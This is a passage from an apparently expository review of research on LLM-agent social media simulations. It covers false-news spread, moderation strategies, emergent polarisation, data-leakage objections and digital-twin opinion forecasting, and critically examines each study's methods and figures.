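Before these experiments, Liu and colleagues compared their agents with 204 people. Each person answered a survey, an agent received a profile based on the answers, and both reacted to the same 30 posts. The average numbers of likes and comments per post did not differ significantly, although people shared slightly more. This shows that agents and people were about equally active overall, which is weak evidence that agents can model individual people. Of 52 demographic groups, 14 showed a significant difference in likes, comments or shares, whereas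 chance alone would produce about seven. The main comparison also combines true and false posts, so it doesn't show whether people were more willing than agents to share the false ones.

OASIS produced the opposite result to MOSAIC. In its million-agent run, celebrity accounts published four pairs of true and false stories, and the false ones led to more posts. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that their agents, like people, prefer new and emotional content. With only four pairs, though, differences in wording could easily explain the result. All four false stories had hashtags such as #EducationCrisis, and none of the true ones did. One of the "true" stories reported record takings for a nonexistent Marvel film, *Avengers: Forever*. The run is therefore poor evidence that agents favour false stories over true ones, but it shows that LLM agents will spread an alarming claim in some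 settings.

### Three ways to moderate false news

Liu and colleagues tested three moderation strategies. In the first, agents write notes on doubtful posts and rate each other's notes, as in X's Community Notes. In the second, a separate LLM fact-checks five posts per step and removes those it labels false with high confidence. The hybrid strategy combines the two. The table gives the average number of shares, likes and comments per post, calculated from the team's published totals.

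| Strategy | GPT-4o: true / false | DeepSeek-V3: true / false | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.8 / 0.2 | 17.1 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 0.9 |
| Community notes | 2.6 / 0.7 | 24.7 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 0 |
| Independent fact-checker | 17.1 / 8.3 | 38.3 / 17.5 | 40.7 / 9.7 |
| Hybrid | 15.8 / 5.0 | 35.4 / 9.4 | 43.1 / 0.3 |

Moderation increased engagement with true content for every LLM and every strategy, as the team concludes. The team also concludes that moderation reduces the spread of false content, but this does not hold in every case. With the independent fact-checker, false posts received at least five times as much engagement as without moderation, whichever LLM ran the agents. The ratio of true to false engagement also fell for GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Community notes did better on that ratio for all three LLMs.

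The fact-checker was often wrong. In the GPT-4o run in the table, it caught 64% of the false posts, but only 22% of the posts it called false were false. Reviewing ten posts per step with web access raised these figures to 90% and 51%. In the hybrid run with Claude, the system caught 81% of false posts and removed no true ones.

In the Claude run, the independent fact-checker caught none of the false posts, yet engagement with true posts rose from 3 to 41 per post, so removing misinformation cannot explain the increase. The agents' instructions change when moderation is on, for example by telling them to watch for false content, and this might have made them more active in general. The increase could also be due to chance, because the published results give one set of totals for each setting and no measure of variation across repeated runs. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that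 fact-checking would increase engagement on a real platform.

### What agents say and what becomes popular

In a separate simulation, 161 agents read and wrote 4,249 posts and explained their actions. Their explanations sound like those of thoughtful readers. Agents most often said they shared a post because they agreed with it (46% of reasons). They most often said they flagged one because of the quality of its information (49%) or because it was misinformation (22%).

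A post's topic had no detectable effect on its engagement, although these reasons suggest that content determines popularity. Engagement was very unequal, with the most popular user receiving about ten times as much as the fiftieth, but the author's age, politics, hobbies and five other characteristics had no detectable effect either. Some reasons did not fit the action they were meant to explain. For instance, 13.5% of the reasons for flagging a post were positive in tone.

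Liu and colleagues suspect the feed determined who became popular. It favours recent posts and gives extra space to followed accounts, so an early lead in followers tends to grow, as it does in Y Social. They also suggest agents may copy whoever acted before them, which would fit the herd effect in OASIS.

Agents could give honest reasons for sharing posts, and those reasons could still fail to predict the overall pattern. Suppose agents agree with nine out of ten posts they see. Each can truthfully say it shared a post because it agreed, but the most shared posts will be those that the feed showed to the most agents. This is plausible, since about 92% of the reasons for sharing were positive. Researchers could test it by assigning posts to feeds at random and checking whether the same ones still became popular. Until someone does, asking agents why they shared a post is a poor way to find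 out why it spread.

### Emotions in real and simulated networks

*Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (Qiang, 2025) compared how emotions pass through replies on Reddit and among LLM agents. The real network came from the forum r/worldnews and had about 9,000 users and 13,000 replies. It contained very active users, clusters, and long back-and-forth exchanges in which the tone often changed.

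The simulated network was generated with DeepSeek's chat model and consisted of 100 separate chains in which user A wrote to B, B to C and C to D. Qiang concludes that LLM simulations fail to reproduce the structure of real discussions, but this design guaranteed a network of 400 users and 300 replies with no clusters or loops, whatever the LLM wrote. The comparison therefore can't show whether LLM agents would form clusters if they could choose whom to answer.

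In a more informative part of the study, Qiang started from a neutral message and asked the LLM for 31 replies in a neutral tone. A sentiment classifier rated 26 as positive and five as neutral. In the next round, almost all the replies were positive. The classifier may have counted ordinary politeness as positive sentiment, and 31 replies to one message is a small sample. But if an LLM makes each reply a little friendlier than the last, anger cannot spread far through a chain of agents.

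### Why information spreads differently among agents

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for their agents' reluctance to share false news. LLMs may avoid posts they are unsure about, and companies train them to be helpful and harmless, which could discourage them from passing on doubtful claims. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review, similarly argues that safety training pushes agents towards polite agreement and affects their actions as well as their words. Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation, for example by running the same agents on a model with and without safety training.

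The closest thing to a test is *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026), which collected three cascades of hateful posts and one harmless cascade from Bluesky, each with more than 2,000 reposts. In a pilot, Huang told the LLM to play a user and asked whether it would repost. Safety refusals were common, and the rate of spread was 0–5% for hateful content and 92% for the harmless post. Huang then asked the LLM to predict how likely the user was to repost, which reduced the refusals. Training can therefore suppress the spread of some content, and at least part of the effect depends on how the researcher words the question. However, an LLM may treat false posts differently from hateful ones.

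There is also evidence that LLMs overstate the link between believing a claim and sharing it. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave LLMs the profiles of people from three surveys and asked them the same questions about false claims. Among the real respondents, belief and willingness to share were only moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.61), while the LLMs' answers showed a stronger link. People also share things because they are funny, shocking or useful against an opponent. An agent that shares only what it believes will therefore pass on fewer false stories, even if nobody has trained it to be cautious.

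Another possible cause of slow spread is that an agent may decide whether to share a post after seeing it once, whereas people often see the same post again as more of their contacts share it. Suppose the chance of sharing is 10% when one contact has shared a post, 30% when two have and 60% when three have. An agent that decides only after the first contact shares the post has a 10% chance of sharing it, compared with about 75% for an agent that decides again after each of the three contacts shares it (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4).

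Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used such a rule in networks of 1,000 agents. Large cascades occurred, but only when many agents shared a post at the outset. In networks with well-connected hubs, reaching half the population took between 56 and 147 initial sharers, depending on the post, whereas a typical Twitter cascade starts with one author. The experiment did not include a version in which agents decided only once, so it shows that posts can spread widely with repeated exposure, but not how much difference the repetition makes.

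Baumann and Starnini also found that spread depends strongly on the network. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%. A simulation with too few ties per agent can therefore underestimate spread even if the proportion of contacts who repost is realistic. In a smaller study, *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that a rumour could reach between 0% and 83% of agents, depending on the network, the agents' profiles and how the rumour was passed on.

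The number of agents is a less convincing explanation, at least for OASIS, because its replays included agents for the people who had produced the deeper cascades on Twitter. MOSAIC's network was much smaller than a real platform, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation, but they did not run the false-news experiment at a larger scale.

Missing routes between users probably matter more. Huang calculated how far each Bluesky post could have spread if it had travelled only along follower ties between the people who reposted it and everyone who saw it had passed it on. The harmless post could have reached 87% of its real size, but the hateful ones only 8–24%. Most of the people who reposted the hateful posts must have found them some other way, for example through a recommender or a search. No change to the agents' personalities could make up for that. (The real hateful cascades were also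 shallow, with depths of 4 to 6 compared with 40 for the harmless one. But Huang assigned a repost directly to the original author whenever no follower tie suggested another source, so missing ties make a cascade look shallower than it may have been.)

*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested these routes by simulating how news of a leak of reviewers' identities at a machine-learning conference spread on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter. Agents could find posts through the accounts they followed, through recommendations or through search. With all the routes open, the simulated volume of activity came within 5% of the real volume on each platform. Removing either the social or the algorithmic routes made the match worse on all three. The algorithmic routes mattered more on RedNote and Twitter, and the social ones mattered more on Weibo. However, the probability of seeing posts from followed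 accounts was 1 on Weibo and RedNote but 0.055 on Twitter. The team seems to have chosen such a specific number to fit the data, and if so, the close match on Twitter is partly due to calibration.

Outside events are the least tested explanation. On a real platform, a television report or a politician's reply can revive a story that had almost stopped spreading, and thousands of people may post about it without seeing each other's posts. The OASIS replays included other posts from the hour before the original message, but no news that broke during the 150 minutes. Murić and colleagues had found in the SocialSim challenge that bursts of activity are hard to predict without such signals. None of the LLM studies described here replayed the same cascade with and without the news of the day.

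## Does polarisation arise by itself? Two simulations without an engagement algorithm

Critics of social media often blame political division on engagement algorithms, which promote the posts that get the most likes, replies and reposts. If users would divide into closed camps even without such an algorithm, changing the feed would help less than many reformers hope. Two teams have investigated this with LLM agents, one using a small platform where agents post, repost and follow each other, and the other using conversations between pairs of agents, with no platform. In both simulations the agents formed opposed camps, unlike the agents in the OASIS polarisation test, which all drifted the same way.

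### How reposts build a network

Larooij and Törnberg, whose review had criticised how researchers validate such simulations, describe a platform with 500 agents in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). Each agent's profile comes from a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The profile includes the respondent's age, gender, income, education, religion, party, ideology and interests, and an LLM adds an occupation and hobbies. GPT-4o-mini runs the agents for 10,000 steps.

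At each step the program picks one agent at random. The agent can write a post about one of ten random news headlines, repost something from its timeline or follow another agent. The timeline has ten posts, five from accounts the agent follows and five from strangers. In the base version, a stranger's post is more likely to appear if it has many reposts.

Reposting, following and exposure then reinforce each other. Suppose Dana follows Eli, who reposts a message by Farid, whom Dana has never come across. Dana sees the message, reposts it and follows Farid. Farid's own posts can then appear in the followed half of Dana's timeline, and Dana's reposts show Farid's messages to Dana's followers, some of whom follow Farid too. Each repost also makes the message more likely to reach strangers. If agents mostly repost messages that suit their party, they mostly discover accounts from their own party,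 and they choose their next reposts from an even narrower selection.

In the base version of Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, popular posts by strangers fill half of every timeline. That is a simple engagement algorithm, so this version doesn't test their conclusion that the problems of social media can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". A variant with a chronological feed, which they treat as one of six interventions, does test it.

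### Clustering, concentration and the "prism"

In five runs of the base version, agents mostly followed others from their own party. The team measured this with the E–I index, (*E* − *I*)/(*E* + *I*), where *E* is the number of ties between parties and *I* the number within them. The index runs from −1, when every tie is within a party, to +1. It averaged −0.84, so about 92% of ties were within a party. With two parties of equal size, random following would give an index of about 0.

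Attention was also very concentrated. The top 10% of agents had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one user has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The most popular agent had 203 followers on average, compared with a mean of about seven across all agents.

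The evidence that extreme voices gained influence is much weaker. Larooij and Törnberg call this effect the "social media prism", a term from the sociologist Chris Bail for the way platforms make politics look more extreme than it is. The correlation between how partisan an agent's profile was and how many followers it had averaged 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in followers. In one of the five runs, this correlation was only 0.01. The average correlation between partisanship and reposts was 0.09.

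### Six interventions

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposals for improving social media, again with five runs each. Four changed how the platform chose strangers' posts, and two hid information from the agents.

| Intervention | What changed | Followers of the most popular agent | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base version) | – | 203 | – |
| Chronological feed | Strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | Much less inequality; partisanship and influence more strongly correlated |
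| Downplay dominant voices | Posts with few reposts get priority | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Boost the other party | Posts by political opponents get priority | 188 | Little change |
| Bridging | Posts that a classifier rates as empathetic and well reasoned get priority | 168 | Weaker link between partisanship and influence; slightly more ties between parties; slightly more inequality |
| Hide statistics | Agents cannot see follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting; little change in structure |
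| Hide biographies | Agents cannot read a user's biography before following | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed cut the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, so the engagement algorithm was responsible for much of the inequality. Partisan clustering stayed about the same without the algorithm. This variant therefore supports only half of the claim that the problems arise without an algorithm, since most of the extreme concentration did not.

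The chronological feed also strengthened the correlation between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in a neutral feed. But the correlation could have risen even if partisan agents gained no followers. It depends on the size of the partisans' advantage relative to the other variation in follower numbers, which the chronological feed greatly reduced. Suppose that an agent one standard deviation more partisan than average has 2 extra followers, and that the standard deviation of follower numbers is 20. The correlation is then 2/20 = 0.1. If the chronological feed cuts the advantage to 1.6 followers and the standard deviation to 8, the correlation doubles to 0.2, even though the partisans' advantage has shrunk. To show that a chronological feed gives extreme users a larger audience, the team would need to report how many followers and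 views those users gained.

Bridging was the only intervention that clearly weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It also moved the E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74, which means that ties between parties rose from about 8% to 13% of all ties. This improvement was modest, since one of the five base runs also had an index of −0.74. Showing agents more posts from the other party had even less effect, because they still engaged mainly with their own side.

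The team presents these results as upper bounds on what each change could achieve on a real platform, because it applied the changes in an extreme form. But the four feed changes affected only five of the ten posts in each timeline, and an upper bound for agents may not hold for people.

### Conversations without a feed

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, simulated agents without a platform, so there is no feed, no likes and no public posts. Most tests use 1,000 agents running on GPT-3.5, and each simulation concerns one subject: support for the Democrats or Republicans, gun control, or a ban on abortion. The agents have no age, job or personality. Each starts with about four contacts and an opinion on a five-point scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). At the start, 40% are neutral and few are at the extremes.

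Every round has three stages:

1. **Self-expression.** Each agent writes a short message giving reasons for its opinion.
2. **Communication.** The agent learns the opinion and reasons of one of its contacts, and the program asks whether it would enjoy continuing the conversation. If it declines, it gets a random new partner. It then writes a message to persuade its partner, and the two become linked for later rounds.
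3. **Opinion update.** The agent reads the messages from its contacts and chooses one of the five opinions again, with new reasons.

Opinions moved away from the starting distribution in fewer than ten rounds. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party support, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Agents also sorted themselves by opinion, with conversations within the same camp rising from roughly 18% of the total to between 48.5% and 88.3%, depending on the subject. Part of this rise was inevitable, because neutral agents belong to neither camp and their number fell. But the agents clearly did prefer their own side, since Piao and colleagues found that only 7–10% of interactions were between opponents, compared with the half expected if two equal camps met at random.

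The team measured polarisation as the average distance from neutral:

*s* = Σ |*k*| *f*ₖ

Here *k* is an opinion from −2 to +2 and *f*ₖ is the share of agents that hold it. The score measures how strong opinions are, not whether they are divided, because it is 2 both when agents are split between the two extremes and when they all hold the same extreme opinion.

In its most useful test, the team replaced the network that the agents had built with a random or fixed one, and a single camp came to dominate. The agents therefore needed to choose their partners to form two lasting camps. This is good evidence that the division depends on interaction, since an LLM that just gave polarised answers about gun control would presumably do so in any network.

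### Removing the LLM's own politics

At first the left-leaning camp was much too large. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already agreed. After one exchange, some right-leaning agents switched to the left, but no left-leaning agents switched to the right. The LLM's output sometimes didn't match the opinion it was assigned. For example, one agent that was supposed to be neutral declared strong support for the Democrats.

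The team then had agents check their own answers and rewrite any that were inconsistent. With these checks, the two camps became roughly equal in size, and polarisation still appeared. Piao and colleagues conclude that interaction, rather than the LLM's bias, causes the polarisation.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that polarisation does not depend on the LLM's left-leaning bias. GPT-3.5 may have other tendencies that push agents apart, such as treating a persuasive message as a reason to hold a stronger opinion. The checks may also account for some of the stability of the two camps. An agent that has changed its mind must reconsider whether the change is "plausible and valid", and an agent that keeps failing the check sits out that stage. The preprint *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the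 checks sent back more than 60% of opinion updates on average.

### What reduced polarisation among the agents

Piao and colleagues tested five interventions on a population that had already polarised over party support. Each ran from round 35 to round 40. The reductions below are on the team's scale from 0 to 2, where the population started at about 1.3. They come from the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

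| Intervention | Reduction in polarisation |
|---|---|
| Tell agents that they do not have confirmation bias | 0.15 (11.8%) |
| Add an influencer that sends neutral messages to everyone | 0.11 (8.8%) |
| Make agents talk to random partners | 0.04 (about 3%) |
| Let agents receive messages only from moderate opponents | 0.02 (between 1% and 2%) |
| Tell agents not to prefer like-minded partners | 0.01 (under 1%) |

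The most effective intervention is the hardest to apply to people. It involves adding a sentence to an agent's prompt that says it has no confirmation bias, which no platform can do to its users. The result mainly shows that the LLM follows the instruction. Piao and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that openness is difficult to recommend to human populations.

When agents heard only from moderate opponents, and so received no messages from their own camp, their opinions hardly changed. If constant agreement had kept the agents polarised, one would expect a larger effect, although the test lasted only a few rounds. The published significance tests compare six successive rounds, which are not independent of each other, so even a tiny *p*-value is weak evidence of what would happen in another run.

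### From the pattern to the mechanism

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the trouble lies in the architecture of social media, where networks grow through emotional sharing. Piao and colleagues point to older "argument accumulation" models, in which people who talk mainly to their own side keep collecting arguments for it. To get from either simulation to a conclusion about real platforms, one has to accept five premises:

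1. The pattern appears among the agents.
2. It arises from their interaction, and the settings, the prompts or the LLM's training text did not supply it ready-made.
3. Real platforms show the same pattern.
4. People respond to posts and to each other as the agents do, at least in the ways that produce the pattern.
5. No other cause explains the pattern on real platforms equally well.

Both teams show that the pattern appears in their simulations, but it is less clear whether it appears on real platforms. Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers still disagree about how common echo chambers are. For their preprint, Piao and colleagues collected eight real distributions of political opinion, in which the right-leaning camp ranged from 19% of users in one Twitter data set to 48% of political blogs. They found that their simulated populations differed less from the real data than the real data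 sets differed from each other. But the real data sets vary so much that many quite different simulations would pass this test. On gun control, 9% of Twitter users were in the middle, compared with 0.4% of agents in the version without self-checks.

Agents may also not choose their contacts as people do. Piao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that LLM-generated social networks are realistic in some respects but overstate political homophily. If so, a simulation in which 92% of ties stay within a party may be reproducing this bias.

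Even with realistic agents, a simulation can show only that a mechanism could produce a pattern. Schelling's model, for example, did not show that mild preferences had segregated American cities, since laws and mortgage lenders had also kept people apart. Division on real platforms likewise has several possible causes, including politicians, partisan news outlets and much more powerful recommenders than the one in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. Both teams are fairly careful about this. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point, and Piao and colleagues dropped "human-like" from their title between the preprint and the journal version, in which they describe their results on interventions as "hypothesis-generating".

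### Do the profiles already contain the answer?

A sceptic could say that the partisan clustering was never emergent. Larooij and Törnberg's agents know which party they support, and an LLM playing a committed Republican will naturally prefer to follow other Republicans. Piao and colleagues give agents no party or background at the start, but they tell each agent what its partner thinks before asking whether it would enjoy more conversation. The team is right that agents are never told to show homophily in the prompts, but asking the question this way encourages the LLM to act out what it has learned about political opponents.

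Larooij and Törnberg's results partly answer this objection. Hiding biographies from agents that were deciding whom to follow made little difference, so the clustering does not depend on them. The posts alone may give agents enough information to cluster. But the objection is mainly about each agent having its own party in its profile, and the test did not remove that.

A better reply is that a preference in the profile does not determine how strong the clustering will be. If agents met equal numbers from both parties, they would have to be 11.5 times as likely to follow someone from their own party for 92% of ties to fall within the party. If the network already made three-quarters of the accounts they met members of their own party, a ratio of about 3.8 would be enough, and the feedback between reposts and follows would supply the rest. Researchers could find out how much of the clustering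 the profiles impose by having agents judge random accounts one at a time, with no network, and comparing those choices with the ones made during the simulation.

The objection has much less force against the concentration of attention. No profile specifies that an agent will have 200 followers. The concentration depends on the feedback loop, and it weakened under the chronological feed, as one would expect.

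### Do the agents remember the result?

A deeper objection is that an LLM's training data may already include the result. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made this argument about another experiment, but it applies equally to the social media simulation Törnberg published with Larooij.

Their target was *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). In its experiment, two agents at a time chose a name from a list, gaining 100 points if they picked the same one and losing 50 if they did not. With changing partners and no central coordination, the whole population eventually settled on one name. Ashery and colleagues presented this as a social convention that emerged spontaneously.

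Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 LLMs, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. An agent could therefore be adapting to its partners or reproducing player behaviour described in the research literature, and an observer could not tell which. Barrie and Törnberg think disguising the names would not help, because the LLM would still recognise the structure. They would want a completely new game or control over the training text.

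In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that recall cannot explain everything they observed:

- The LLMs thought they were playing against a single opponent. If every agent had stuck to its first successful name, as they recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed.
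- Populations favoured some names over others, even when agents tested alone had no preference.
- A small group of agents committed to a different name could overturn an established convention. An agent following a memorised script should have kept to the winning name.
- Populations running on one version of Llama sometimes abandoned a convention with no such group present, while those running on other LLMs did not.

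These are good replies for the naming game, where nothing in the training text indicates which name should win. The objection is much stronger for political simulations, because the training text includes a great deal about how Democrats and Republicans treat each other, and about echo chambers in particular.

If agents simply acted out the knowledge that societies polarise, they should also have formed two camps in Piao and colleagues' random and fixed networks. They did not, so recall of this outcome probably does not explain the polarisation. But an LLM could still have learned from its training text how partisans behave, including that they avoid each other, and agents following this stereotype could then form two camps through real interaction.

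Researchers use LLMs because they have learned from human writing, so some reliance on training text is unavoidable and even desirable. Barrie and Törnberg point out that research affects people too. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach the predicted result in coordination games. The difficulty is that articles about polarisation describe the most divided users more often than the many who rarely think about politics. A simulation with invented parties and an unfamiliar dispute, such as whether a town should build a canal, would give the LLM fewer stereotypes to follow. If the camps formed just as strongly there, the case for a general mechanism would be better.

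Most researchers have not yet ruled out the simpler forms of the problem. *The PIMMUR Principles* covers 35 studies of polarisation and echo chambers. Of those that gave enough information to judge, only 46% avoided instructions that pushed agents towards the expected result. Also in 46%, most of the LLMs tested could not tell what the experiment was about.

### Other LLMs, other profiles, other group sizes

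Both polarisation results hold when the LLM is changed. Larooij and Törnberg found the same general patterns with Llama and DeepSeek-R1. Piao and colleagues found polarisation with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and also when the topic was immigration or the claim that the Earth is flat. A peculiarity of one LLM is therefore unlikely to be responsible. The training-data objection still applies, because all these LLMs have learned from much the same text.

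The mix of agents can change the result. When Piao and colleagues gave more agents a tendency towards selective exposure or confirmation bias, polarisation increased. Bin Tareaf's varied societies were less segregated than the uniform ones. Bin Tareaf also describes debates among uniform agents with no network structure, which moved towards agreement. LLM agents therefore do not polarise under all conditions, and anyone who claims that polarisation "arises by itself" needs to specify the assumed profiles and choices of partner.

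Group size may also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), a follow-up to the naming-game research, reports that interaction can magnify an LLM's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Piao and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 and 2,000 agents, which suggests that it is stable in that range but not that it would hold on a platform with millions of users.

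### People in a polarised network

Neither simulation involved people, but Donkers and Ziegler (2025) recruited 122 for *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*. They placed each participant alone on a platform resembling X, with 30 agents debating a universal basic income. Half the participants saw a polarised debate and half a moderate one. Within each half, some participants had a balanced feed, some had one that was 70% in favour of a basic income, and some had one that was 70% against. Participants had ten minutes to read, like, comment, repost and follow.

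They noticed the difference between the debates easily. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants perceived | Polarised debate | Moderate debate |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Emotion | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| Division into groups | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| Bias | 3.51 | 2.92 |

Participants also commented less in the polarised debate, with an average of 0.28 comments against 0.77. But their opinions on a basic income did not change significantly. The largest shift, 0.41 points against the idea, occurred among those who saw a polarised debate and a feed that was mostly opposed, and it could be due to chance. (The number of participants is not entirely clear. The paper reports 946 interactions and an average of 6.91 per person, which implies 137 people.)

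Participants in the study could tell an angry debate from a calm one and reacted differently to each, so researchers can use LLM agents to write debates for controlled experiments with human volunteers. However, one participant thought all the messages were AI-generated and too similar, and the study did not compare the debates with one written by people.

Donkers and Ziegler imposed the polarisation themselves, so their study does not show that agents polarise as people do. They set the agents' opinions near the two extremes, held them fixed and told agents with stronger opinions to write with more emotion and certainty. A formula made agents more likely to follow others who agreed with them. The agents had also finished writing before the participants arrived, so participants who argued with them could not get a reply.

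The lack of opinion change contrasts with Piao and colleagues' simulation, where most neutral agents took sides on gun control and abortion. The two results don't contradict each other, because ten minutes of reading is a much weaker influence than many rounds of personal persuasion, and a basic income is a less partisan subject. But a prompt that asks an agent to choose its opinion again after every round gives it repeated chances to change its mind, while people scrolling through a feed seldom face that question.

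## Copying real users one by one: Twitter networks and an Italian election

Piao and colleagues' agents had no real counterparts, so nobody could check whether an agent's opinion changed when a particular person's did. Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) attempted that harder test in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* by creating one agent for each user in two Twitter networks and forecasting how each user's opinion would change. They report errors less than half as large as those of the best older model. But some of their numbers are inconsistent, and they treat the mood of a user's tweets as the user's opinion.

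### Two networks of Twitter users

The first network comes from 1.1 million tweets about COVID-19, and the second from 1.7 million tweets about the 2020 US election with the hashtags #Trump and #Biden. The team linked two users if one had mentioned the other, and weighted each link by the number of mentions. They kept the largest connected group in each data set, which gave about 700 users for COVID-19 and 500 for the election.

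A text classifier rated each tweet as negative, neutral or positive. The team combined each user's ratings for a day into a number from −1 to +1 and treated it as the user's opinion that day.

They used the first 70% of the period for calibration and the last 30% for validation, and kept only users who were active in both. Each agent entered the validation period with its user's latest opinion. From then on, the simulation ran without new data.

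### What the team copied from each user

Each agent has a long list of attributes, which the team took from its user's calibration data:

- how far the user's tweets rely on personal credibility, emotion or argument
- the user's position in the network, such as the number of contacts
- numbers of followers and followed accounts, posting rate and frequency of interaction
- scores for emotions such as anger, fear and joy
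- the user's own opinion score and sentiment
- stubbornness, meaning resistance to other people's opinions
- influence, meaning the average effect of the user's initial opinion on where everyone ends up

To estimate stubbornness, the team assumed that a user's next opinion lies between the user's current opinion and that of the user's contacts:

*o*ᵢ(*t*+1) = λᵢ *o*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − λᵢ) *m*ᵢ(*t*) + error

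Here *o*ᵢ(*t*) is user *i*'s opinion on day *t*, *m*ᵢ(*t*) is the weighted average opinion of the user's contacts, and λᵢ is the user's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user's opinion is 0.6, the contacts average −0.2, and the next day the user's opinion is 0.4. The user has moved a quarter of the way towards the contacts, so λ is 0.75. With many days of data, a regression finds the λ that fits best.

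This method can mistake random variation for influence. Suppose the moods of a user and a single contact vary independently around 0, by the same amount. The best forecast of the user's next mood is then always 0. But the formula can only produce values between the two current moods, and on average the midpoint is closest to 0. The regression therefore gives a stubbornness of about 0.5, as if the user were half guided by the contact.

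### How an agent updates its opinion

At each step, Mistral-7B, a small open LLM, receives the agent's attributes, current opinion and full history of earlier opinions and reasons. It also receives each contact's current opinion in the simulation and one of the contact's real posts. It returns a new opinion with reasons. The program takes the first number in the response and limits it to the range from −1 to +1. (If a response began "After reading 2 posts", the program would record an opinion of +1.)

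The contacts' posts stay the same throughout the validation period, and the agents do not write new ones. This keeps real posts from that period out of the forecast. But an agent reads the same few tweets at every step while only the opinions and its own memory change, so the simulation makes less use of language than an LLM would allow.

### Four classical models of opinion

Berjawi and colleagues compared the agents with four purely numerical models. In the formulas, *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, and the weights add up to 1.

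- In the DeGroot model, each agent adopts a weighted average of its own opinion and its contacts' opinions: *o*ᵢ(*t*+1) = Σ *w*ⱼᵢ *o*ⱼ(*t*).
- In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each agent also has a fixed inner opinion *s*ᵢ that keeps pulling it back: *o*ᵢ(*t*+1) = α Σ *w*ⱼᵢ *o*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − α) *s*ᵢ. The sum covers only the contacts, and α is the agent's openness to influence.
- In the Hegselmann–Krause model, each agent averages its own opinion with those of all contacts within a distance ε of it: *o*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1/*n*) Σ *o*ⱼ(*t*), where *n* is the number of opinions in the average.
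- In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, agents meet in pairs. If their opinions differ by no more than ε, each moves part of the way towards the other: *o*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *o*ᵢ(*t*) + μ(*o*ⱼ(*t*) − *o*ᵢ(*t*)).

The Friedkin–Johnsen model combines an inner opinion that never changes with an expressed one that does, according to *Finding low-tension communities*, so the model can represent lasting disagreement. The last two models were designed to explain fragmentation and polarisation, according to *Opinion dynamics on non-sparse networks with community structure* (2024).

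Suppose Nora's opinion is 0.2, and she has two contacts, Omar at 0.6 and Pia at −0.8.

| Model | Settings | Nora's next opinion |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | Weights of 0.5 for herself, 0.3 for Omar and 0.2 for Pia | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | α = 0.4, inner opinion 0.5, weights of 0.6 for Omar and 0.4 for Pia | 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8) + 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32 |
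| Hegselmann–Krause | ε = 0.5, so Pia is too far away to count | (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 |
| Deffuant–Weisbuch | ε = 0.5, μ = 0.25, and she meets Omar | 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.3 |

If she met Pia in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, her opinion would stay at 0.2.

### The reported results

The twin had the lowest average error on every measure. The table compares its average over 15 runs with the best classical model for each measure.

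| Measure | COVID-19: twin | COVID-19: best classical model | Election: twin | Election: best classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error per user | 0.150 | 0.309 (Hegselmann–Krause) | 0.121 | 0.312 (Hegselmann–Krause) |
| Gap in polarisation (variance) | 0.106 | 0.240 (Friedkin–Johnsen) | 0.115 | 0.223 (Hegselmann–Krause) |
| Gap in homophily (correlation across ties) | 0.120 | 0.250 (Friedkin–Johnsen) | 0.180 | 0.323 (Hegselmann–Krause) |
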